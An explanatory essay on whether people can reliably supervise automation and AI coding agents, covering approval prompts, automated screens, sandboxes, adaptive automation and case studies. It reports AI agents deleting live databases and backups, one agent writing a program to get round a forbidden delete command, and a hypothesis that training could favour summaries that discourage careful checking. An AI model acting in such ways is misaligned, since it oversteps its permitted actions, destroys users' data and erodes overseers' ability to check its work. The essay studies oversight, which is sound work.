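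Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

Some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because someone who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt. To see whether this could explain the whole increase, suppose users always interrupt *m*% of turns with manual approval and *a*% without it. Treating shares of sessions as shares of turns:

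0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often without manual approval as with it. That difference seems too large, so experienced users probably do step in more readily.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

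Neither trend shows whether experienced users are complacent, because neither measures how much checking their work required. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible, so it is reasonable to let many of the others run and correct them later. But in the silent-defect experiment, people with more experience with agents were no better at finding mistakes.

Reviewing an agent's actions only afterwards can be sensible when the agent edits files with saved earlier versions, but complacent when it can reach a live database. Researchers could test for complacency directly by planting dangerous actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group stops.

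### The deleted course platform

Alexey Grigorev was supervising Claude Code on 26 February 2026 when it deleted the live database of his online course platform, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He said in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had switched off the permission prompts.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases in the cloud. Terraform records what it manages in a "state file". That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began building duplicates. He saw that it was creating about 100 items instead of five or six, and stopped the agent.

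Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates and fetched the state file from the old computer. He did not notice the agent unpack the file into the working folder, so that Terraform's record now listed the live system. The agent said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this was simpler than deleting items separately, and Grigorev let it.

| Step of the rescue | Unwanted duplicates | Destroy command |
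|---|---|---|
| Notice | Saw an unexpectedly long list | Read the agent's announcement |
| Understand | Asked why, and learned that the record was empty | Thought the command would delete only duplicates |
| Decide | Chose to stop the agent | Chose to let it continue |
| Act | Cancelled the command | Did nothing |
| Stabilise | Began removing the duplicates | Had to recover the database afterwards |

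The second rescue failed because Grigorev did not understand the situation. He had read the announcement and could have stopped the agent, but he did not know that the state file had changed. The pilots of Asiana 214 made a similar mistake when they relied on an autothrottle that had changed mode.

A permission prompt might not have helped, because he already thought the command was reasonable. A list of everything to be deleted would have been more likely to help, since an unexpected list had alerted him the first time.

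The command also deleted the automatic backups, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the set-up mistake on the new laptop, while OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes it to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. These explanations are compatible. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had also rejected the agent's advice to keep a new website separate from the course platform. He accepts responsibility, and the details come from his own account.

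In another accident, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management company, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A human supervisor had no realistic chance to step in. Bainbridge advised making the response automatic for failures that unfold within seconds.

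### Alternatives to constant approval

If agents asked for approval less often, and about more important choices, people might take each request more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous. Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough alone, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Approving a plan can also give people a false sense of security. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

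There is more direct evidence for automated screening. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default in new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers. The screen reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

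Such a screen could also make each prompt more likely to concern a dangerous action. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At those error rates, the screen would flag about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 would find that one in six was dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. It might therefore have allowed Grigorev's destroy command, because he had accepted it.

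Evidence from real use is less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users who chose screening may have worked on different tasks. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that screening is better than constant manual approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

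Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer who carefully checks one important change may do much better than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts, but the tester study did not measure this.

Making actions reversible limits the damage when both the person and the screen fail. The evidence for this comes from accidents, not trials. Grigorev recovered his data only because there was a copy the agent could not delete. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has added protection against deletion. His first report also describes a nightly test that restores the database from a backup. Recovery cannot undo everything, because nobody can recall confidential data once someone else has copied it.

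A sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks, can keep an agent away from a live system. Grigorev came to prefer sandboxes to blocking particular commands after reading about an agent that could not use a forbidden delete command and wrote a program to do the same thing. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and tasks that need network access break the isolation. It gives no accident rates for them. Code written in a sandbox can still have silent defects, which someone has to find before the code is used elsewhere.

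## Changing the division of work to keep supervisors engaged

Automated screens, backups and sandboxes limit the damage when a supervisor misses something. Another approach is to make misses less likely by changing the supervisor's job. This starts with function allocation, or deciding which parts of a task go to the machine and which to the person.

### Who does what

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. It included a list of what people and the machines of the day each did better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce:

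| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
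| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his co-authors noted that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over if it broke down. They also wanted operators to have active tasks to keep them alert and aware of the traffic. A designer who follows the list but ignores this advice may give people the job of monitoring and taking over, which Fitts and his co-authors doubted they could do.

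Dividing work by whole tasks is also too coarse, because a machine can do part of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. Each of the four stages of a task, from acquiring information to acting, can have its own level of automation. An air traffic controller's task of keeping two aircraft apart could divide like this:

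| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Controller asks pilots for their positions | Radar and software track every aircraft |
| Analyse it | Controller estimates whether the aircraft will come too close | Software predicts the conflict |
| Decide | Controller chooses which aircraft should turn | Software chooses |
| Act | Controller radios the instruction | Software sends it |

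A designer could automate the first and last rows and leave the controller to judge the conflict and choose the turn. *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), describes a 2005 experiment that gives this division some support. Students did simulated air traffic control, and automation that switched on when they were busy helped more with acquiring information and carrying out actions than with analysis and decisions.

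Leaving people only the final action may do little to keep them engaged. In a 2008 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins also review, students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. All three automated versions diagnosed faults, but they differed in whether the student or the machine worked out the repair and carried it out. When the diagnosis was wrong, students followed it about half the time with every version, even when they carried out the repair by hand. In a 2001 experiment, a diagnostic aid gave no support in 10% of trials. People coped more consistently if the aid normally guided their own search for the fault than if it gave them a diagnosis. These results suggest that supervisors who have to catch a wrong analysis need to do some of the analysis themselves.

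### The dispute over Fitts's list

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject lists of this kind. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automating one part of a job changes the other parts, because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine. For example, a nurse who once judged whether a dose looked right may start judging whether the barcode scanner has accepted it. Dekker and Woods would ask how people and machines can work well together instead of who does what.

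De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of cooperation are hard to disprove and do not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. They defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory that explains designers' choices, not as a set of instructions. The list is simple and fits the way aviation, robotics and driving divide the work, with machines doing the routine parts. De Winter and Dodou accept that some of its 11 statements may no longer hold.

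The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the list can correctly predict what companies will automate even if the work left over makes a bad job. The list's human column is also less accurate than it was in 2011, when de Winter and Dodou could still describe people in highly automated systems as the ones who improvise and reason inductively. AI agents now do a good deal of both, so following the list literally would leave an agent's supervisor with little to do except check its work. Designers still have to allocate functions, but Dekker and Woods's objection is a good reason to test the whole resulting job, including the new tasks that automation creates.

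### Automation that adjusts to the person

The division of work does not have to stay fixed. Adaptive automation changes the machine's share during operation, in a loop like a thermostat's:

1. The system estimates how busy the person is, how well they are performing or what the situation demands.
2. It compares the estimate with a threshold.
3. If the estimate has crossed the threshold, the system takes over a task or returns one to the person.
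4. The change affects the person's workload, and the system measures again.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* says the aim is to keep workload within a suitable range, since too little work can be as dangerous as too much. The system should therefore take over work in a crisis and give some back in a quiet period.

Designers can choose between several triggers, or combine them:

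| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | An emergency procedure begins | Ignores how well this person is coping |
| Performance | The person misses several signals | Someone who mostly watches does little that software can measure |
| Physiological signals | Brain activity, heart rate or eye movements suggest overload | Emotion, speech and differences between people also affect the signals |
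| A model of the operator | Software predicts overload from the situation and the person's past behaviour | Depends on an accurate prediction |

The system may then reassign a whole task or only one of its four stages. It can also reschedule tasks or change what information the person sees.

In adaptable automation, the person decides how much the machine does. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives pilots an extra task when they may already be overloaded. Adaptive automation avoids that burden but can surprise people. O'Hara and Higgins cite a suggestion that operators will more readily accept a machine that does something they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

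### Returning a task for ten minutes

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better supervisors afterwards. The set-up resembled that of the 1993 complacency experiment, with monitoring engine gauges as the automated task and three 30-minute sessions.

| Group | Who monitored the engine |
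|---|---|
| "Model-based" | Everyone took over from the automation for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session |
| "Performance-based" | The same, but only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard |
| Control | The automation throughout |

Every group caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, both adaptive groups caught significantly more. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. If this is a relative gain, someone who had been catching 30% of failures would then catch about 50%.

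The result supports giving people regular manual work, which may also help them keep their skills. It is weaker evidence for a system that senses what people need, because the "model-based" group improved after a change that came at the same time for everyone, so a simple timetable might be enough. The experiment also ended 40 minutes after the period of manual work, so it does not establish how often people would need another. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage automation failures.

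Kaber and Endsley also changed the automation on a timetable in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004). Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while doing a separate monitoring task. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the students' performance on the targets and their situation awareness depended mainly on how much of the task the machine did. Low levels of automation produced the best performance, and intermediate levels produced the best awareness. Switching automation on and off mainly affected workload and the monitoring task, so good timing does not make up for automating the wrong parts of a task.

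### Reading the operator's body

In a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell, which O'Hara and Higgins review, participants controlled four simulated drones and chose targets. The system measured signals from their brain, heart and eyes. When these signals indicated that a person's workload had passed a threshold, the system slowed the task down and made messages about the drones easier to reach. Performance was 50% better with this help than with no help, but the gain may have come from the help itself and not from its timing.

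A yoked control can separate these explanations. Each person whose own signals control the automation has a partner who receives the same changes at the same moments, regardless of the partner's own signals. If the first person does better, it is probably because the changes matched their state. O'Hara and Higgins describe one such experiment, in which people whose own brain signals controlled the automation did better on a tracking task than their partners and reported less workload.

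Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found no such benefit. Forty students tracked a target, managed resources and watched for automation failures. For half of them, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic according to an index of engagement:

engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The engagement index is based on the strength of brain activity in three frequency bands, beta, alpha and theta, and a higher index means more engagement. Half the students had the switching controlled by their own signals. The other half were yoked partners, whose switching followed another student's signals instead. The two groups did not differ significantly on any task, including catching failures. Among students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency, those whose own signals controlled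 the switching had better situation awareness, but this comparison probably involved only about 20 people.

In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues gave students a button that automated the tracking task for 10 seconds. These students managed resources less well and reported a higher workload than their yoked partners, who received the same help without asking for it. This may be due more to the button's design than to adaptable automation in general, because students had to keep asking for help every 10 seconds. In a 2012 study of people supervising several vehicles, participants who chose the level of automation performed better but had a higher workload than those whose level changed with their performance.

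A compromise is to let the system choose how to divide the work but allow the person to overrule it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* reports that this arrangement improved performance in a test with a simulated robotic arm. People in what appears to be the same study liked it better than either automatic or manual changes alone. When they had to choose between those two, they preferred to make the changes themselves, partly because automatic changes sometimes confused them.

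Most of these experiments used students in short simulations. They show that adaptive automation can improve performance, but not that it reliably makes professionals better at catching rare failures.

### How the loop goes wrong

A badly designed loop can keep switching back and forth. Suppose a system measures workload on a scale from 0 to 100, helps whenever it is above 60, and lowers it by 20 points when it helps. A person at 70 receives help and drops to 50. The help then stops, workload returns to 70, and the cycle repeats. If help starts above 65 but stops only below 40, the person stays at 50 and the help stays on. When the demands of the task are steady, the loop avoids this cycle if

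starting threshold − stopping threshold > drop in workload caused by the help

Physiological measures rise and fall quickly, so noisy signals can also cause rapid switching. O'Hara and Higgins cite a proposal to wait briefly before each change to confirm that the person's state has altered, but this also delays help. The engagement index in the experiments by Bailey and colleagues covered the previous 20 seconds, which is far too slow for a driver with five seconds to respond. Such a system might keep people ready for a failure, but it could not react in time to help them during a sudden one.

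Misread signals add to the problem. The index was updated every 2 seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. If 1% of readings wrongly triggered a change, there could be up to 18 unnecessary changes an hour, though the errors would tend to cluster because the readings overlap.

Even an appropriate change in the division of work may come at a bad time. In a 2007 experiment with Tetris, switching from manual to automatic play or back disrupted players' concentration. A 2011 study of people operating ground robots found that switching did the most harm when they were already busy. In a car, each return to manual driving is also a takeover, which can be followed by more than half a minute of unsteady steering. Frequent short handbacks could therefore keep a driver alert but make much of the driving worse.

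Extra settings also give people more opportunities for mode confusion. Vogl and colleagues sensibly recommend clear signals, with ample warning, of when and why control is changing, but each signal also interrupts the supervisor.

Silent failures expose a more basic weakness. A supervisor struggling with misleading output from the automation will show a high workload, and a loop that tracks only workload will respond by giving the automation more to do. The system therefore needs to check the automation as well as the person.

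The same ideas could apply to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could adapt to signs of fatigue in its user, such as spending less time on each review while approving just as many actions. They warn that employers could use this data to judge staff, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to satisfy it. For example, a user could wait 10 seconds before clicking "approve" without reading anything.

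### Planted failures

An organisation can also keep the same division of work and make failures more common by planting harmless ones. Airport security software does this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. American Banker reports that Leigh Coney, a consultant, gives banks similar advice and also suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

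In the driving-clip experiments, viewers missed a smaller share of hazards when hazards were more common, which suggests that planting extra ones could help. Adding 100 clips with planted hazards to 1,000 clips with 10 real hazards would raise the hazard rate from 1% to 10%. If planted hazards have the same effect as real ones, viewers would miss about 4 of the 10 real hazards instead of 6, based on the miss rates in those experiments. They would have to watch 100 extra clips to catch two more real hazards, and would probably raise more false alarms.

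Very reliable machines require many more planted errors. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, raising the error rate to 10% takes about 1,100 planted errors for every real one. An organisation could use far fewer if it only wanted to measure attention, but small tests are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 56% and 94%.

Errors planted to test supervisors have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to tell them apart. Obvious typing mistakes would not test whether a programmer can find a silent defect. Supervisors may also start to dismiss real failures as tests, so the system should reveal each planted error as soon as the supervisor responds to it or misses it.

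This method suits work that people can review before it takes effect. Anthropic could plant dangerous commands in its tester study because it had made sure they would not run. A carmaker could plant a steering failure in a simulator, but not safely on a motorway.

### Answering before the machine does

People can also commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This practice also creates a record of how well people perform without help.

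People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's can still be swayed by it. In the study of rare blood diseases, physicians gave their own diagnosis first, but biased answers from the language model could still mislead them. The method is safer if the first answer affects the final decision and the person cannot simply replace it.

For example, a hospital could send every disagreement to another expert. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no cases and a machine is right about 95%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in

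0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14% of cases

The doctor and the machine will both be wrong in only 0.5% of cases. If the other expert settles every disagreement correctly, the error rate falls from 5% for the machine alone to 0.5%. In practice, the benefit will be smaller because the expert will make mistakes and difficult cases are likely to mislead both the doctor and the machine.

However, the doctor has to do the full task every time. This may be acceptable for reading a scan, but someone who had to write a program before seeing the agent's version would gain little from the agent. For such work, it is more practical to commit to only part of the answer first, such as a list of tests that the code must pass. Users may also resist. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

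### Sharing the controls

In shared control, the person and the machine act at the same time. For example, a car can push gently on the steering wheel to guide the driver along the lane while the driver keeps steering. The driver can feel which way the car is steering and resist it, so there is no sudden change from watching to driving.

But people can come to depend on guidance even while their hands are busy. O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2015 driving study in which continuous steering guidance had worse effects on lane-keeping than aids that left drivers to steer alone some of the time. On the Volvo test track, requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes. Shared control is therefore more likely to help if the driver still has to decide where to steer.

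A different design reverses the usual roles. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues investigated a system in which the person drives and the automation steps in when an eye tracker detects distraction. The machine watches for rare lapses, and the driver keeps practising but gives up most of the convenience of automation. The design depends on the monitoring system, which may not notice a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

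### Taking turns

Rotation limits how long any one person has to watch. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break, which is good reason to expect some benefit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and dividing long jobs into shifts. Coney recommends rotating reviews between teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for missed errors, and sometimes using outside reviewers, who are less accustomed to the system.

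A fresh supervisor is more alert but knows less about what has been happening. The manual operators Bainbridge described arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to catch up. If supervisors change every 30 minutes and overlap for 5 minutes each time, the organisation pays for 35 minutes of work per 30 minutes of cover, about 17% more. A 15-minute overlap would raise this to 50%. Rotation is therefore easiest where a newcomer can understand the situation quickly, as when reviewing separate X-rays. It is harder when supervising an AI agent halfway through a long task, and impossible for a person driving alone, who has no one to swap with.

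## Whether human supervision can be relied on

### Better machines and worse supervisors

Rotation, planted failures and manual practice may help supervisors catch more failures, but they will not catch them all. Safety therefore depends on the machine and the supervisor together:

accidents = machine failures × share the supervisor misses

Suppose a machine fails 1,000 times a year and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures, causing 100 accidents. A better version fails only 100 times, but the supervisor checks it less and misses 60% of the failures. Accidents fall by 40%, to 60, even though the supervisor is six times as likely to miss a failure.

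Accidents increase only if misses grow by a larger factor than failures shrink. Small changes to the example can bring this about:

| Change to the example | Accidents with the old machine | Accidents with the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 |
| Failures fall fivefold instead of tenfold | 100 | 120 |
| The supervisor used to miss only 2% | 20 | 60 |
| People use the new machine twice as much | 100 | 120 |

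Total harm can also rise while the number of accidents falls. If the new machine fails only in the most dangerous situations and each accident does twice as much damage, its 60 accidents do as much damage as 120 of the old ones.

A designer who tests the supervisor on the old machine will measure a 10% miss rate and predict 10 accidents from the new machine's 100 failures, but there will be 60. The driving-clip experiments showed that rarity alone can cause much of this error.

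The miss rate must also be measured on the failures that reach the supervisor. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the automated screen had missed. Using the overall rate in a safety argument would have implied that people caught about 16 of those 116.

### The case against relying on supervisors

Governments often require human oversight without testing whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasize that officials may overrule the machine, and others require meaningful human involvement.

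Ben Green identifies two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and allows agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility for the harm, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and provide evidence that people can oversee it.

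Green treats how good human oversight could be at its best as an open empirical question. The argument is therefore a strong objection to assuming that oversight works, but it does not show that oversight must fail.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their premises have very different levels of support:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| People approve agents' actions without checking them enough | Direct evidence, including Anthropic's tester study |
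| Repeated approvals make people less attentive | Some direct evidence, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| People who delegate work to AI learn less | Trials with programmers and school students |
| Long use of AI erodes skills that people already have | Mixed evidence, mostly from work other than supervising agents |
| Careless approvals train agents to discourage careful checking | A hypothesis |

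The last premise describes a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer treats approvals as evidence of success, training may then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users may check even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that agreed with them too readily, so the first part of the loop is plausible. But they present the whole loop as a possibility and cite no observed case of it.

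Early evidence suggests that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity. But writing essays is a different task from supervision, and a brain measurement does not show how many errors someone would catch. In the silent-defect experiment, experience with AI agents did not make programmers detectably worse at catching errors. To test directly whether supervising agents weakens this skill, researchers could measure how many planted errors people catch before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who worked without agents.

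One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan as an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Both are reasons to expect people to adapt slowly, but neither shows that better training or working conditions would fail.

### The case for supervision under the right conditions

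A more optimistic position is that people can supervise machines if they have enough time, information that lets them check the machine, authority to overrule it, the skill to act, and a manageable workload. In most of the failures in earlier sections, the supervisors lacked at least one of these. The Air France 447 crew, for example, had authority and several minutes to respond, but they had misleading information and too little training.

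Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a case in which a supervisor succeeded. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers reported an American nuclear attack. He correctly judged the alarm to be false because the system had reported only a handful of missiles, and he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more. His reason for doubting the system was independent of the system's own confidence. One famous success does not show how often other officers would have made the same choice.

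A manageable workload is hard to arrange because people can have too much to check or too little to do. Hallsworth points out that both problems can affect the same person on the same day and need almost opposite remedies. In a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that Hallsworth describes, people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Less checking might help them, but it could make a bored supervisor less attentive. Adaptive automation is one attempt to avoid both problems.

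#### Patriot and Aegis

Two American missile defence systems offer a rough comparison of how organisations prepare supervisors. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify an aircraft or missile and fire at it without a human command, or leave those steps to the crew. CSET reports that the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default and trained crews with rote drills. The Navy had several sailors help identify each target and taught them that the equipment could be wrong.

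During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the Patriot incidents that year, the system required a person to confirm the engagement, and that person confirmed a mistaken identification. The crews had the authority to refuse, but their training had emphasised speed and trust in the system.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse accident. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

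These cases support the claim that training and rules affect how much people rely on a machine. They do not show which approach is safer, because nobody can calculate an error rate from a few disasters without knowing how many targets the crews identified correctly. Patriot also had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for human judgement. The *Vincennes* shows that trained, sceptical people under extreme stress can make a fatal mistake even when the machine gives them the correct answer.

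#### AI-supported breast screening

Breast screening gives supervisors much better conditions. A radiologist has more than a few seconds to study the image and can judge it for themselves. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

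| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, and a 44% reduction in the work of reading scans. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the 18% upper limit is just within that margin.

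The higher sensitivity also needs care. The trial counted it as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published figures can be used to estimate that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have become dangerous.

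The MASAI trial is good evidence that people and AI can work well together in routine care. It is weaker evidence that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because it had no AI-only group and the researchers did not deliberately give radiologists wrong advice. When Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong ratings on purpose, the radiologists often failed to correct them. These findings are compatible because an AI that is usually right can improve overall results even if people rarely correct it.

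#### Combining people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' g to express differences in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The result depended on who was more capable to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). Three sets of results that used the same design included these two:

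| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference.

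This is a problem for the optimistic position, because AI has improved a great deal since those experiments. More tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews, where the person's corrections do more harm than good. However, the meta-analysis measured ordinary performance, and supervisors are usually there to prevent rare disasters. A supervisor who makes 10 small mistakes but stops one catastrophe may lower the accuracy score and still be worth having. The effects also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single job.

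How people and AI combine their answers may also matter. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone, because people and AI made different errors. Pooling several answers preserves those differences, but a supervisor who sees the machine's answer first may repeat its error.

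### Removing the need for a quick rescue

The third position is that people will sometimes be slow, absent or wrong, so the machine must be able to reach a safe state without them. Bainbridge recommended this for failures that unfold within seconds.

Some nuclear reactors now give staff far more time to respond. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after the accidents its safety systems are meant to handle, without operator action or outside power. Water flows from tanks by gravity, and heat keeps it circulating. Staff can use that time to understand the problem and arrange more water. Such protection fails if staff switch it off by mistake, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

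Fighter pilots can have only a second or two to avoid a crash. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the ground. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid a crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. It waits this long so that it does not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose. It can save a pilot who has fainted and could not respond to a warning. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

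These designs suit their problems because the ground does not move and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Uber's test car could not have used such a simple rule, because it faced a moving pedestrian that its software had not correctly identified.

#### Driverless cars and remote staff

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. When a situation is unclear, a car can stop and send a query to remote staff, whom the company calls "fleet response" agents. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes their job as answering these queries about particular situations. Unlike a takeover request in a Level 3 car, a query does not require anyone to take the controls within seconds.

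Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo was assessing its own cars, and the comparison depends on matching the roads and conditions. Still, a difference this large over so many miles is good evidence that a car can be safer than ordinary drivers without a human backup on board.

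Crash figures leave out other kinds of harm. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

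Remote workers who easily keep up with normal demand can fall behind when many self-driving cars need help at once. Suppose 10 workers each answer one request per minute, and they serve 1,000 cars that each need help once every five hours. Normally they receive only about three requests a minute. If a blackout causes 500 requests within 10 minutes, they can answer only 100 in that time. The other 400 will take another 40 minutes to clear, even if no more arrive.

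Sharing a few supervisors among many machines works when the machines need help at different times. A blackout, a flood or a software fault can make them all need help at once, so the average number of requests is a poor guide to whether the staff can cope.

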